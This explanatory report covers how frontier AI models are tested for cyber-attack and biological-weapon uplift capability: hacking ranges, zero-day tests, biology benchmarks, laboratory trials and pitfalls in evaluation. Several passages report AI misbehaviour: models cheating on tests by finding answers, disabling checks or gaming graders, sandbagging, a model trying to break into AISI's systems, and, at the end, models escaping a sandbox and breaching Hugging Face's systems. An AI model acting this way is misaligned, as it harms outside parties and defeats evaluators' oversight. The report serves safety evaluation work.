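AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network with about 20 machines in four separate sections. The attacker starts with a foothold in the network and tries to take it over and steal data from a protected database. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI groups into nine milestones, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In the set-up described in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), a simple agent program lets the model run a command, read the result and choose its next action, using standard security tools. When the record of the model's work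 grows too long, the program condenses it so that the model can continue.

Each attempt has a budget of 100 million tokens, which cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached the limit, so a larger budget would probably have raised its score.

#### What ten attempts can show

AISI found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. AISI reported in May that a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. In July, an early checkpoint of Opus 5 completed it in 8 of 10, according to onyxdigital.

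Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's true success rate, meaning the share it would complete if AISI could run the test thousands of times. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of rates that fit the result reasonably well. For a success rate p in n attempts, one common formula, the Wilson interval, is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

| Model | Completed attempts | 95% interval for the true rate |
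|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| Claude Opus 5, early checkpoint | 8 of 10 | 49% to 94% |

The intervals for the two Mythos Preview checkpoints overlap considerably. Overlap does not prove that two models are equally good, so a direct comparison is better. If the checkpoints had the same true ability and nine of the 20 attempts succeeded, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more successes about 37% of the time. The results from this range are therefore weak evidence that the later checkpoint was better.

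A tester would need about 42 attempts with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30% and 60%. At $85 per attempt, that would cost about $3,600 per model. Mythos Preview costs more to run, perhaps five times as much as an Opus model according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, so testing it would cost about $18,000. That seems a modest price for evidence that might affect a release, although the extra runs can be difficult to fit in when testers have access for only a few days.

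AISI had other evidence that the checkpoint had improved. The checkpoint completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had completed it before. Help Net Security, in *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, describes this range as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The first checkpoint had failed there, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure was weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. Even failing all ten attempts would be compatible with a true success rate as high as 28%.

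Differences between checkpoints can also mislead people following the public debate. Epoch AI found that some people who thought Mythos Preview's abilities were exaggerated had been discussing an earlier version. Published scores should identify the checkpoint as well as the model.

#### What 32 steps imply

Suppose that all 32 steps were equally hard and that success at one did not affect the others. If p is the chance of getting past each step, the chance of finishing is:

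P = p³²

The model can retry a step until its tokens run out, so p is the chance that it eventually gets past the step. If p were 90%, the model would finish only about 3% of its attempts. A 30% chance of finishing requires p to be about 96%, and a 60% chance requires about 98.4%. Small gains in reliability can therefore double a model's success rate on a long attack.

The steps clearly vary in difficulty. Mythos Preview completed roughly 220 steps in total, 96 of them in its three successful attempts, so its seven unsuccessful attempts averaged about 18 steps. They would have averaged about 12 if every step were equally hard. The model seems to have passed the early steps easily and then got stuck at a few harder ones, so a tester can learn more from where the attempts ended than from the average number of steps completed.

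Irregular, which builds hacking tests for developers, has a separate set of long scenarios called CyScenarioBench. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 9 of 10 scenarios at least once but succeeded in only 59% of attempts on average. The average matters when an attacker gets only one chance, but an attacker who can keep trying may need only one success. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 27%. onyxdigital lists 47.0% for Mythos 5, but that figure came from Anthropic's own run on nine scenarios, so the comparison does not show that Astra was the stronger model.

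### The missing defenders

AISI's ranges have no active defenders and lack much of the security software that a well-run company would use. The tests also don't penalize a model for actions that would set off an alarm. On a real network, security staff might notice the intrusion, disconnect the machine and change the stolen passwords.

Even a small risk of detection can matter over a long attack. As an invented example, suppose that each of 32 steps carried a 5% chance of being caught, and that being caught ended the attempt. A model that would otherwise finish 60% of the time would then finish about 12% of the time. A capable model might learn to act more quietly if detection were penalized, but a test range without that penalty cannot show whether it would.

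AISI therefore concluded from its April results only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once given access. It said it could not be sure about well-defended ones. The finding is still serious because many organisations have weak security. The range also does not test getting into the network, which may be easy for an attacker who buys a stolen password.

Progress on defended ranges has been slow. In February 2025, Ghanem described plans to include defensive tools. In April 2026, AISI said its future work would use ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks, but in July it still listed the absence of defenders as a limitation. Other researchers have begun to set AI attackers against AI defenders in simulated networks, and the results vary greatly between networks.

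Irregular tests evasion, or avoiding detection, with a group of short tasks. Astra succeeded 52% of the time, almost the same as Sol's 51%, but Astra scored 100% on Irregular's tasks in network attack and in finding and exploiting flaws. This is some evidence that evasion has improved more slowly than other skills, but it is not strong evidence, because the whole suite has only 22 tasks.

AISI has also tried models on a real system with defences, its own research platform. Over two weeks, staff used several models to look for configuration mistakes in a staging copy, which is used for trying out changes. They found several real problems, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. The exercise shows that models can find weaknesses in a defended system. AISI was looking for faults to repair and did not test whether a model could avoid detection.

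### Unknown flaws in real software

Evaluators can make a test more realistic than one with planted flaws by asking a model to break into current software. If the model succeeds by using a flaw that nobody has reported, known as a zero-day, it cannot have copied the answer from its training data. The tester must then report the flaw to the software's maintainers. Once they repair it, the test is harder to repeat, and later models are more likely to have seen the answer in training.

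Irregular's FrontierCyber suite contains 226 challenges based on real software and hardware. Some require finding a new flaw, while others can be solved with a known flaw in a realistic configuration. In Irregular's tests, Astra solved 86 challenges and Sol solved 34. Astra's success rate was 63% on challenges labelled Easy, 30% on Medium and 39% on Hard. It did better on Hard than on Medium, so the labels seem to be an uncertain guide to what is difficult for models. Neither model solved any of the seven Elite challenges.

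The new flaws Astra found affected a widely used database and a modern mobile phone, among other products. In one case, Astra gained control of a process in a common browser, but Irregular had disabled a protective barrier for the test. An attacker would have needed another flaw to take over the browser as most people use it. Irregular observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

OpenAI's own tests had a different result. Its experts gave Astra the source code of a browser and an operating system, ordinary research tools, and up to 64 subagents (copies of the model working on parts of the problem in parallel). The experts supervised for safety but could not suggest ideas. OpenAI reported that Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, although staff later found that the version it attacked lacked some of the usual protections. Astra adapted the attack to the official release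 in another 12 hours. It also went from ordinary user rights to full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

OpenAI also made 22 challenges from software similar to what it uses internally. All but one involved unknown flaws. Astra solved ten and Sol solved one.

OpenAI's long runs may explain why it saw successes against hardened products and Irregular did not. The targets also differed, and neither company has published enough detail for outsiders to determine the cause. Results can also depend on what testers give the model. According to The Decoder, XBOW, a security company that tested Mythos Preview with a team of ten experts, found that removing access to a running system reduced the model's performance more than removing the source code. Many real flaws arise from how people configure and connect software, which a model cannot determine from the code alone.

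People using Mythos Preview to protect their own software have found far more flaws. Anthropic's Logan Graham said the model's early users had found many thousands of serious ones within a few weeks. The severity ratings were estimates, and the total leaves out searches that found nothing. To compare models, a tester also needs the number of attempts and the cost.

OpenAI concluded that Astra met its Critical threshold, which covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. The browser and operating system attacks show that Astra could do this in two cases. Deciding whether that amounted to "many" systems required more judgement, especially since Irregular had seen no success against fully hardened targets. OpenAI was probably right to act without waiting for more cases, because each further success would have produced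 another working attack on software that people rely on.

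## Testing whether a model helps people make biological weapons

Biology evaluators have to rely on indirect evidence. Their methods range in effort from a set of questions that a computer marks to a laboratory trial that occupies more than a hundred people for two months. The more labor-intensive methods provide more evidence of what a person could do with a model, but developers have often released stronger models by the time the results appear.

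### Question sets

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about practical laboratory work, many of them about why an experiment has gone wrong. SecureBio left out openly hazardous material. For each question, a model must pick out every correct statement from a list of 4 to 10 (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). Random guessing would succeed about once in 16 tries with four statements and about once in 1,000 with ten, so 50% is a much better score than on an ordinary multiple-choice test.

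The experts who provided the human baseline had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except AI models and colleagues. Virologists at work can take days and consult colleagues, so the test compares models only with experts working under exam conditions. In 2025 the leading model outscored 94% of the experts. SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release in April 2026 and found that it outscored all of them, with 52.0% against an expert average of about 22%. Since the percentage of experts outscored can't rise any further, only the raw score can show further progress.

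SecureBio's private question sets cover common laboratory techniques, work on the human pathogens that an expert panel considered most open to misuse, and knowledge that only a few specialists have. Keeping questions private matters because some volunteers in Zhang and colleagues' study found questions from two public benchmarks posted in full online.

Refusals make the scores harder to compare. GPT-5.5 refused almost none of the pathogen questions, while the older Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of them and scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the rest. This may be because Opus 4 answered only the easier questions. Testers who exclude refusals from a score should publish the refusal rate with it.

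Mueller and Donoughe of SecureBio acknowledge that how benchmark performance translates into real-world risk is an open question. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* gives one reason for doubt, which is that many existing benchmarks use charts and images that scientists selected for publication, whereas ordinary laboratory work produces failed experiments and ambiguous pictures. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced a set of 100 tasks based on raw experimental data. Question sets are most useful for screening, since a high score gives an evaluator reason to pay for a more realistic test.

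### Long written tasks

In a long written task, the model has to produce something closer to a working document, such as a plan for a whole experiment. Experts have to write a detailed marking scheme and often grade the answers themselves, so each task costs far more than a short question. But long tasks let evaluators test whether the model can identify what matters without being told.

*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tests how well AI agents decide which experiment to do next, a skill that question sets mostly miss. (It is unrelated to LAB-Bench, the question set that US testers used in 2024.) It takes 20 real decisions from the records of drug and genomics laboratories, gives the agents the evidence available at the time, and compares their choices with what the laboratory did. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each met about 41% of the marking criteria. The agents interpreted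 past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they had the relevant knowledge but had failed to apply it.

The laboratory's decision may not have been the only good one, so a score of 41% may be slightly too low. But the result suggests that a model can answer a question correctly when asked and still fail to raise it unprompted. A novice relying on that model would probably miss the question too.

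### Agent tasks with biological software

Some biological work is done entirely on a computer, so evaluators can watch a model do it. SecureBio's ABC-Bench has three such tasks, ranging from designing pieces of DNA to programming a laboratory robot. GPT-5.5 outscored the median human expert, although it sometimes lost marks for trivial mistakes, such as wrongly indented code. In an earlier check, scripts written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high ran on a real robot and produced the intended DNA.

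*Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, RAND, 2026) tested seven agents on choosing and operating specialised biological software. The agents could manage the first steps, which might lower the expertise a user needs. An agent that can start a design program may not be able to design something useful with it, and the RAND team recommended testing design ability separately.

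#### Rebuilding restricted tools

Some developers of biological AI tools withhold the code or the trained model to prevent misuse. Withholding them protects little if a general-purpose coding agent can rebuild the tool from its published description. In October 2026, AISI and SecureBio tested whether agents could do this. Their study, *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), gave four agents the training data for each of three tools and 12 hours on one graphics processor, without internet access. The agents also received either the abstract or the full text of the paper describing the tool. They could build the tool however they liked, and a separate computer then scored the result against the original.

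The table gives each agent's average over three attempts, as a percentage of the original tool's score. The first tool is an unnamed commercial program for designing molecules. The second, ProteinMPNN, designs protein sequences and has been public since 2022.

| Agent | Molecule tool, abstract only | Molecule tool, full paper | ProteinMPNN, abstract only | ProteinMPNN, full paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
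| Claude Opus 5 | 101.6% | 100.7% | 101.0% | 109.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.8% | 99.5% | 82.1% | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 100.7% | 99.2% | 87.1% | 92.0% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 100.5% | 99.9% | 67.9% | 76.7% |

Giving the models the full paper instead of just the abstract raised scores by five to nine points for ProteinMPNN and not at all for the molecule tool, so publishing only an abstract would have given a tool's developer little protection. Each attempt cost only about $13 for the molecule tool and $19 for ProteinMPNN. Kimi K3 and Qwen are open-weight models, so anyone can run them without the models' developers monitoring their use.

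No agent clearly rebuilt the third and most complex tool, RFdiffusion3, which generates protein structures. Judging by scores alone, GPT-5.6 Sol appeared to match it, but Sol had submitted a table of known structures and looked up its answers there. Opus 5's best attempt reached 60% of the original's score, but its structures were much less varied, which may have made the test easier to pass.

The two successes have weaknesses too. ProteinMPNN's public code may have been in the agents' training data, and Muthupandiyan and colleagues found moderate evidence that the agents had memorised it. Memorisation is less likely for the molecule tool because its code is private, but every agent reached the original's score, so the test was not demanding. Each score also covers only one function, and an agent that optimises for it can beat the original without building a better tool. Someone copying these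 tools in practice would also need to collect the data to train them.

For simpler tools, the results in AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) support its warning about restricted access. The results may understate what the best models can do, because the researchers also tried Claude Fable 5, but it refused the task.

### Expert red-teaming and the GPT-5.5 assessment

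In expert red-teaming, specialists talk freely with a model and look for dangerous help that fixed tests would miss. They can follow up on a vague answer or notice when a confident one is wrong. Their findings depend heavily on who they are and how long they have, and another team can't repeat the exercise exactly.

SecureBio combined this method with its question sets and agent tasks to assess two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5, which it had access to from 2 to 9 April 2026. Three biologists with PhDs and a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spent about 22 hours talking with the models. They judged the models' scientific reasoning to be strong and nuanced. When one version was asked to plan follow-up work from a set of samples and a research aim, it proposed experiments that largely matched a study not yet published.

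OpenAI had switched off the filters that screen biological content, but the models still refused some requests, which limited what SecureBio could learn. On ABLE, a set of nine tasks that use protein design tools, the newer version refused so often that SecureBio could draw few conclusions. It also sometimes said it was refusing and then carried on with the task, or offered an "alternative" that answered the original request. Scoring every refusal as zero would therefore have underestimated both what the model could do and how often it helped.

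SecureBio found that the models usually steered dangerous requests towards general discussion. It thought this would limit the help novices got, but that experienced people might still benefit from high-level advice on where research gets stuck and how to use design tools. It concluded that help with sophisticated planning by experts "remains a critical biosecurity consideration". SecureBio had not systematically tried to defeat the safeguards, so it could not say whether they would stop a determined user.

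That was a useful warning for OpenAI, but it rests on three people's judgement of models that kept their refusal training.

### Trials of planning and computer-based work

Human trials measure uplift directly, and participants in the early ones produced written work. In January 2024, OpenAI reported on a trial with 50 PhD-level experts and 50 students. GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy scores by an average of 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. RAND's exercise that year also found no significant effect.

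Anthropic's 2025 trials had more influence on a model's release. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, using either the internet alone or the internet and a model without safeguards. Those who used Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as the control group, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to release that model under stricter protections. However, Zhang and colleagues point out that previous trials of this kind had only about 8 to 10 participants. In Anthropic's earlier trial with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

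Anthropic has since tested people with more training. Its April 2026 trials for Claude Mythos Preview involved 33 PhD-level biologists. Participants with a model averaged 64% of the available marks, compared with 37% for those with only the internet. These trials are better evidence about skilled attackers than any novice trial, but they still measure only what people can write down.

In AISI's study of non-experts, a model raised the odds of writing a feasible virus-recovery protocol by a factor of 4.7. The study included work in a real laboratory, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. Transformer also reports that in AISI's internal studies, novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help. It is hard to say how much of that success came from the model without knowing how many people took part and how often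 a comparison group succeeded.

Zhang and colleagues tested problem-solving on a computer rather than planning. They recruited 10 people without science backgrounds, who alternated between working with and without AI models, and 47 people with technical backgrounds, who each worked in only one of these conditions. The tasks came from eight benchmarks, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest. When working with AI, they could consult several leading models from mid-2025.

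Overall, people with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), though this is probably a ratio of odds, not of scores, because the largest gain on any one benchmark was about fourfold. Novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four benchmarks that allowed the comparison.

The models often scored higher alone than novices did with the models' help. Participants must sometimes have rejected good advice or failed to ask for it. A trial with poorly prepared volunteers can therefore underestimate how much a model would help someone who trusted it, at least on tasks the model can complete alone. The models' high scores also mean that the 4.16 figure partly measures how well people copied answers, which would help them less in a laboratory.

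### The Active Site laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of AI help in a real laboratory. The researchers work mainly at Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked alone on five harmless tasks that stood in for the stages of recovering a virus. They had 39 four-hour sessions.

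An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models had no safety classifiers. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI before being assigned to a group. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

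The main measure was how many people completed all three central tasks. Four people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five who had only the internet (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small. By itself, the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

The group with models did better on other measures. In the task of keeping cells alive, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of these, a larger share of the group with models reached the step. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers designed that analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence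 than the main result, but it makes a modest benefit more likely than none.

Participants who had access to models thought them less helpful in week eight than in week two, while those without access became more convinced that a model would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

### How many people a trial needs

Suppose that 10% of people can complete a task without a model and 20% can complete it with one. Researchers commonly design a trial to have an 80% chance of detecting such an effect, known as its power, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no effect. If p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

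n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With the example's numbers:

n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01 = 196

The trial therefore needs about 200 people per group, or 400 in all. It would need about 680 per group to detect a rise from 10% to 15%.

Active Site had fewer than 80 people per group, which would give it only about a 40% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 10% to 20%. Its researchers had planned for a much larger effect, with success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect that. But the tasks proved much harder than experts and pilot tests had suggested, and only 6.6% of people succeeded without a model. A trial would need about 320 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling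 of that rate.

Planning trials usually score each participant instead of recording a pass or fail, so they need fewer people. Detecting a difference of one standard deviation (a measure of how much individual scores vary) takes about 17 people per group. The table shows the approximate effect size that each of three trials had an 80% chance of detecting.

| Trial | People per group | Smallest effect it could reliably detect |
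|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025, scored plans | 8 to 10 | 1.3 to 1.5 standard deviations |
| OpenAI, 2024, scored answers | About 25 experts or 25 students | 0.8 standard deviations |
| Active Site, 2025, three tasks completed | 76 and 77 | A rise from 6.6% to about 22% |

All three trials could miss an effect large enough to matter. Small trials also tend to exaggerate the effects they do find. With ten people, an effect usually has to look very large to reach statistical significance, and repeating the trial will often give a smaller figure. Anthropic's figure of 2.5 is therefore better evidence that Opus 4 helped than of how much it helped. Zhang and colleagues got more information from their ten non-scientists by testing each person many times in both conditions, but ten people are still a narrow sample of the public.

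Enlarging the Active Site trial to 400 people would take more than 62,000 hours of participants' time. A less demanding improvement would be to use a proper pilot to choose tasks that perhaps a third of people can complete unaided, and to specify in advance that progress through intermediate steps is a main measure. Such a trial could detect smaller effects, though it would provide less evidence about whether anyone could finish the whole job.

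### Why high scores and weak laboratory effects can both be true

Experts write benchmark questions with the right terms and the information needed to answer them. A novice in a laboratory may not know which details matter or recognise a bad answer. In the Active Site trial, 40% of participants with access to models never uploaded a picture for analysis, although laboratory work relies heavily on visual judgement. Heavier use of the models did not predict success in the cell task, so more access alone would probably not have helped.

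*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found that wrong advice also contributed to the trial's result, which many people had read as proof that novices lacked hands-on skill. The team, from SecureBio and RAND, studied conversations and laboratory notebooks from the group that had access to models, focusing on a task in which participants had to choose materials on a computer before starting work by hand.

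The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that most had failed in the lab work. But many had requested both right and wrong materials, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used the right materials and the right general approach in their final attempt. The 12 successes are 41% of those 29, compared with 21% of the original 56.

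If all 60 had made the right choices and then succeeded at that 41% rate, about 25 would have completed the task, roughly twice the actual number. This estimate may be too high, because people who chose well may also have had better manual skills. Even so, a model that corrected one kind of mistake could substantially raise the success rate in the laboratory without teaching anyone manual skills.

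Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes and that the older models did much worse with poorly written questions. They expect that a new trial might find more uplift. That seems likely for this task, but they replayed old problems rather than testing new models with new volunteers. Stronger models could also fail to get people through the next step, since even the 29 people who had prepared correctly mostly failed.

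### Whether laboratory skill is still a barrier

Sceptics of biological risk from AI argue that instructions are a small part of making a weapon. An attacker also needs materials, equipment and tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing the work and find hard to write down. Active Site's result partly supports them. Its novices had a stocked laboratory, expensive equipment and unlimited attempts, and almost all still failed to complete the central tasks. A real attacker would first have to obtain the laboratory and equipment, and then make repeated attempts, without attracting attention, which the trial didn't test.

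Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak of SecureBio reply in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in weeks without supervision, while diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills. As evidence that these skills are common, they note that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022 and that 7,500 students a year enter an international competition to engineer biological systems.

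Those students had teachers, so an isolated novice might not do as well, but the numbers do show that many people are not novices. The Active Site results also fit the idea that some tasks are harder than others. More than half of the group without models learned to keep cells alive, which experts had expected to be hard to learn alone, but few completed the longer sequence. Their 156 hours in the laboratory were about a month of full-time work, and a determined attacker could spend much longer.

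Automation may reduce the need for manual skill. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into experiments and run the equipment. People still built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and dealt with some equipment failures, and the demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, not cells or animals. Turner notes that the AutoDNA study did not measure how much such a laboratory would help a novice. For now, the people running the laboratory need the expertise that the person making the request would otherwise need, and they could refuse the request.

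SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* accepts that biological harm requires materials and physical work. For that reason, SecureBio expects dangerous biological ability to appear gradually, as models help people with more parts of the work, with no single event that makes the danger obvious. In cyber, experts had long agreed on many of the milestones on the way to dangerous ability, but in biology, policymakers could be surprised both by when it arrives and by what counts as dangerous.

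SecureBio supports its warning with an index that combines several benchmarks and has risen steadily across generations of models. As with the individual benchmarks, nobody has established how much a higher score on the index changes what people can do in a laboratory. SecureBio also wants governments to require the kind of tests it sells. But its point about measurement is sound, because the physical barriers that make an attack difficult also keep testers from seeing how close a model has come to enabling one.

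The evidence is most reassuring about complete beginners using mid-2025 models. It is much less reassuring about people with laboratory training, who already have the manual skills the novices needed and can better tell good advice from bad. Public laboratory trials have concentrated on novices. The most valuable next study would be a trial of biology graduates using current models. It might also need fewer participants than another trial with beginners, because more graduates should succeed without a model's help.

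## Making sure the results are valid and the test stays contained

A cyber or biology test can make a model look weaker or stronger than it is, and it can cause harm if the model acts on systems outside the test. Correcting a misleadingly low score can increase the risk of harm, because it usually means giving the model more computing power, harder tasks and fewer safeguards. In July 2026, models working under those conditions broke into real companies' systems and tried to deceive real people.

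### Why a model may look weaker than it is

A small token budget is the easiest of these errors to measure. For AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in mid-2026, researchers ran the same models at budgets ranging from low to high. About 8% of AISI's narrow cyber tasks yielded only when a model could use at least 10 million tokens, and some took up to 50 million. A tester with a lower limit would have recorded all of these as failures. Long tasks suffer most, because the tokens a model needs rise with the time a skilled person would need:

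tokens needed ∝ (human time)^b, with b between about 0.7 and 1.0

A task that takes a person ten times as long needs 5 to 10 times as many tokens. An hour-long task needs millions of tokens, and a week-long one needs billions.

The token budget also changes how fast models seem to improve. AISI estimated that the best models could complete two-hour tasks 80% of the time when given 2.5 million tokens per task, and 14-hour tasks at the same success rate when given 50 million. At AISI's earlier rate, with task length doubling every 4.7 months, that sevenfold difference equals about 13 months of progress. The 14-hour figure is rough because the longest task in AISI's suite that spring was 12 hours.

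Newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones. For models released over the previous year, AISI found that the trend in time horizon was about 60% steeper at the larger token budget. If the time horizon doubled every 4.7 months at the smaller budget, it would double about every 2.9 months at the larger one, growing 17-fold in a year instead of sixfold.

More tokens do not improve scores on every test. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code, so small budgets are probably a bigger problem in cyber tests than in biology question sets. A score that is still rising as the budget grows is only a minimum estimate of what the model can do. AISI now tests at several budgets and is trying to work out how large a budget must be before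 more tokens stop helping.

Safeguards lower a model's score if testers count refusals as failures. For example, if a model refuses 40 of 100 tasks and solves 36 of the other 60, its raw score is 36%. But it might have been able to solve some, all or none of the tasks it refused, so its true score could be anywhere from 36% to 76%.

Poor tools and faulty tasks are harder to notice because the failures they cause look like any other failures. AISI warns that a pass rate alone doesn't show how much better a model would do with more engineering effort.

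A model could also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. It might do this if it inferred that a high score would lead to restrictions. In December 2025, AISI published a comparison of ten ways to detect sandbagging. It tested them in an auditing game, where investigators try to identify the models that are hiding something. Testers can also look for simple warning signs, such as a model that fails easy tasks but solves harder ones of the same kind. A faulty task can produce the same pattern, so the sign is only a reason to investigate further.

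### Leaked answers, worn-out tests and cheating

A model may have seen a test's answers during training, as OpenAI suspected when Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. It may also find them during the test. Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI in late 2025, searched the centre's old test records and found two kinds of cheating. In solution contamination, a model gets information that reveals the answer. In grader gaming, it exploits a weakness in the automatic marking to earn credit without doing the intended work.

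| Test | What the models did | Runs solved by cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, hacking challenges | Searched the internet for answers and walkthroughs | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | Looked up later versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | Switched off checks in the code | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, known software flaws | Crashed the server instead of exploiting the intended flaw | 4.8% |

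These are minimum figures. On CVE-Bench, cheating could add almost five percentage points to a score, enough to reverse the ranking of two similar models.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines cheating as any action that breaks a task's rules or goes outside its scope to reach the goal by a shortcut. Every model AISI checked tried to cheat in some of its cyber runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports a rate of 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. That is much higher than CAISI's figures, partly because AISI counted failed attempts as well as successful ones. More capable models did not cheat more often, and AISI suspects that training details matter more than ability.

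AISI says that, to its knowledge, no successful cheating has inflated its published scores, because staff read the records by hand. Testers with a week's access may not have time to do this. Cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Discarding every run that involved cheating can understate what a model can do. A model that breaks into the marking system has not solved the task, but it has shown a hacking skill, perhaps a more dangerous one than the task required. Testers should score such a run as a failure on the task and report separately what the model did.

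Once the best models nearly always pass a test, it is saturated and needs a harder replacement, but the replacements now saturate quickly too. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, have already beaten AISI's toughest range. Making tasks very hard also gives models more reason to look for a way around them. When a configuration mistake made one AISI test impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's test systems. It did no damage, but AISI thinks the attempt could have succeeded against weaker security.

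### Reading the record of a run

The transcript of a run contains the model's commands, their results and any reasoning the model wrote down. Reviewers can use it to check whether a successful model followed the intended route. When a model failed, they can see whether it lacked the skill, refused, ran out of tokens or was given a broken task.

The record of one run can fill dozens of pages, so testers use other AI models to search the records, and people check what the models find. In October 2026, AISI released Transect, a free tool that helps reviewers follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript. Automatic monitors still miss some cheating. AISI estimated how often its monitor missed it by testing the monitor on cases that people had already found.

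Checking a sample by hand has a limit that is easy to calculate. If a reviewer reads n randomly chosen successes and finds no cheating, the highest rate of cheating that fits the result, with 95% confidence, is roughly:

3 / n

If a reviewer finds no cheating in the records of 50 successes, up to about 6% of all successes could still involve cheating, assuming the reviewer recognises it when it appears.

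Asking a model about its behavior is an unreliable way to detect cheating. In AISI's experiments, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. They often did not mention the cheating in their written reasoning, and some considered whether an action was cheating and then took it anyway.

Records are also harder to interpret when a model knows that it is in a test. In April 2026, AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in an isolated test environment on its research platform. The agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. A model with that knowledge could hold back to seem harmless, or study how the testers mark its work and tailor it to their criteria, without showing either behaviour in its written reasoning.

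### The incidents of July 2026

Testers normally run an agent's commands in a sandbox, which AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes as an isolated environment that limits a model's access to external systems. In July 2026, models acted on real systems during cyber tests at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI, but for different reasons.

#### OpenAI

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a sandbox failure while the company was running the ExploitGym benchmark on models with reduced safeguards. The test computers were not supposed to reach the internet, but they could use an internal service that supplied software packages. From 8 July, the models used flaws in that service to get online and looked for ExploitGym answers. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems and obtained limited private data. A research model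 that OpenAI had not planned to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

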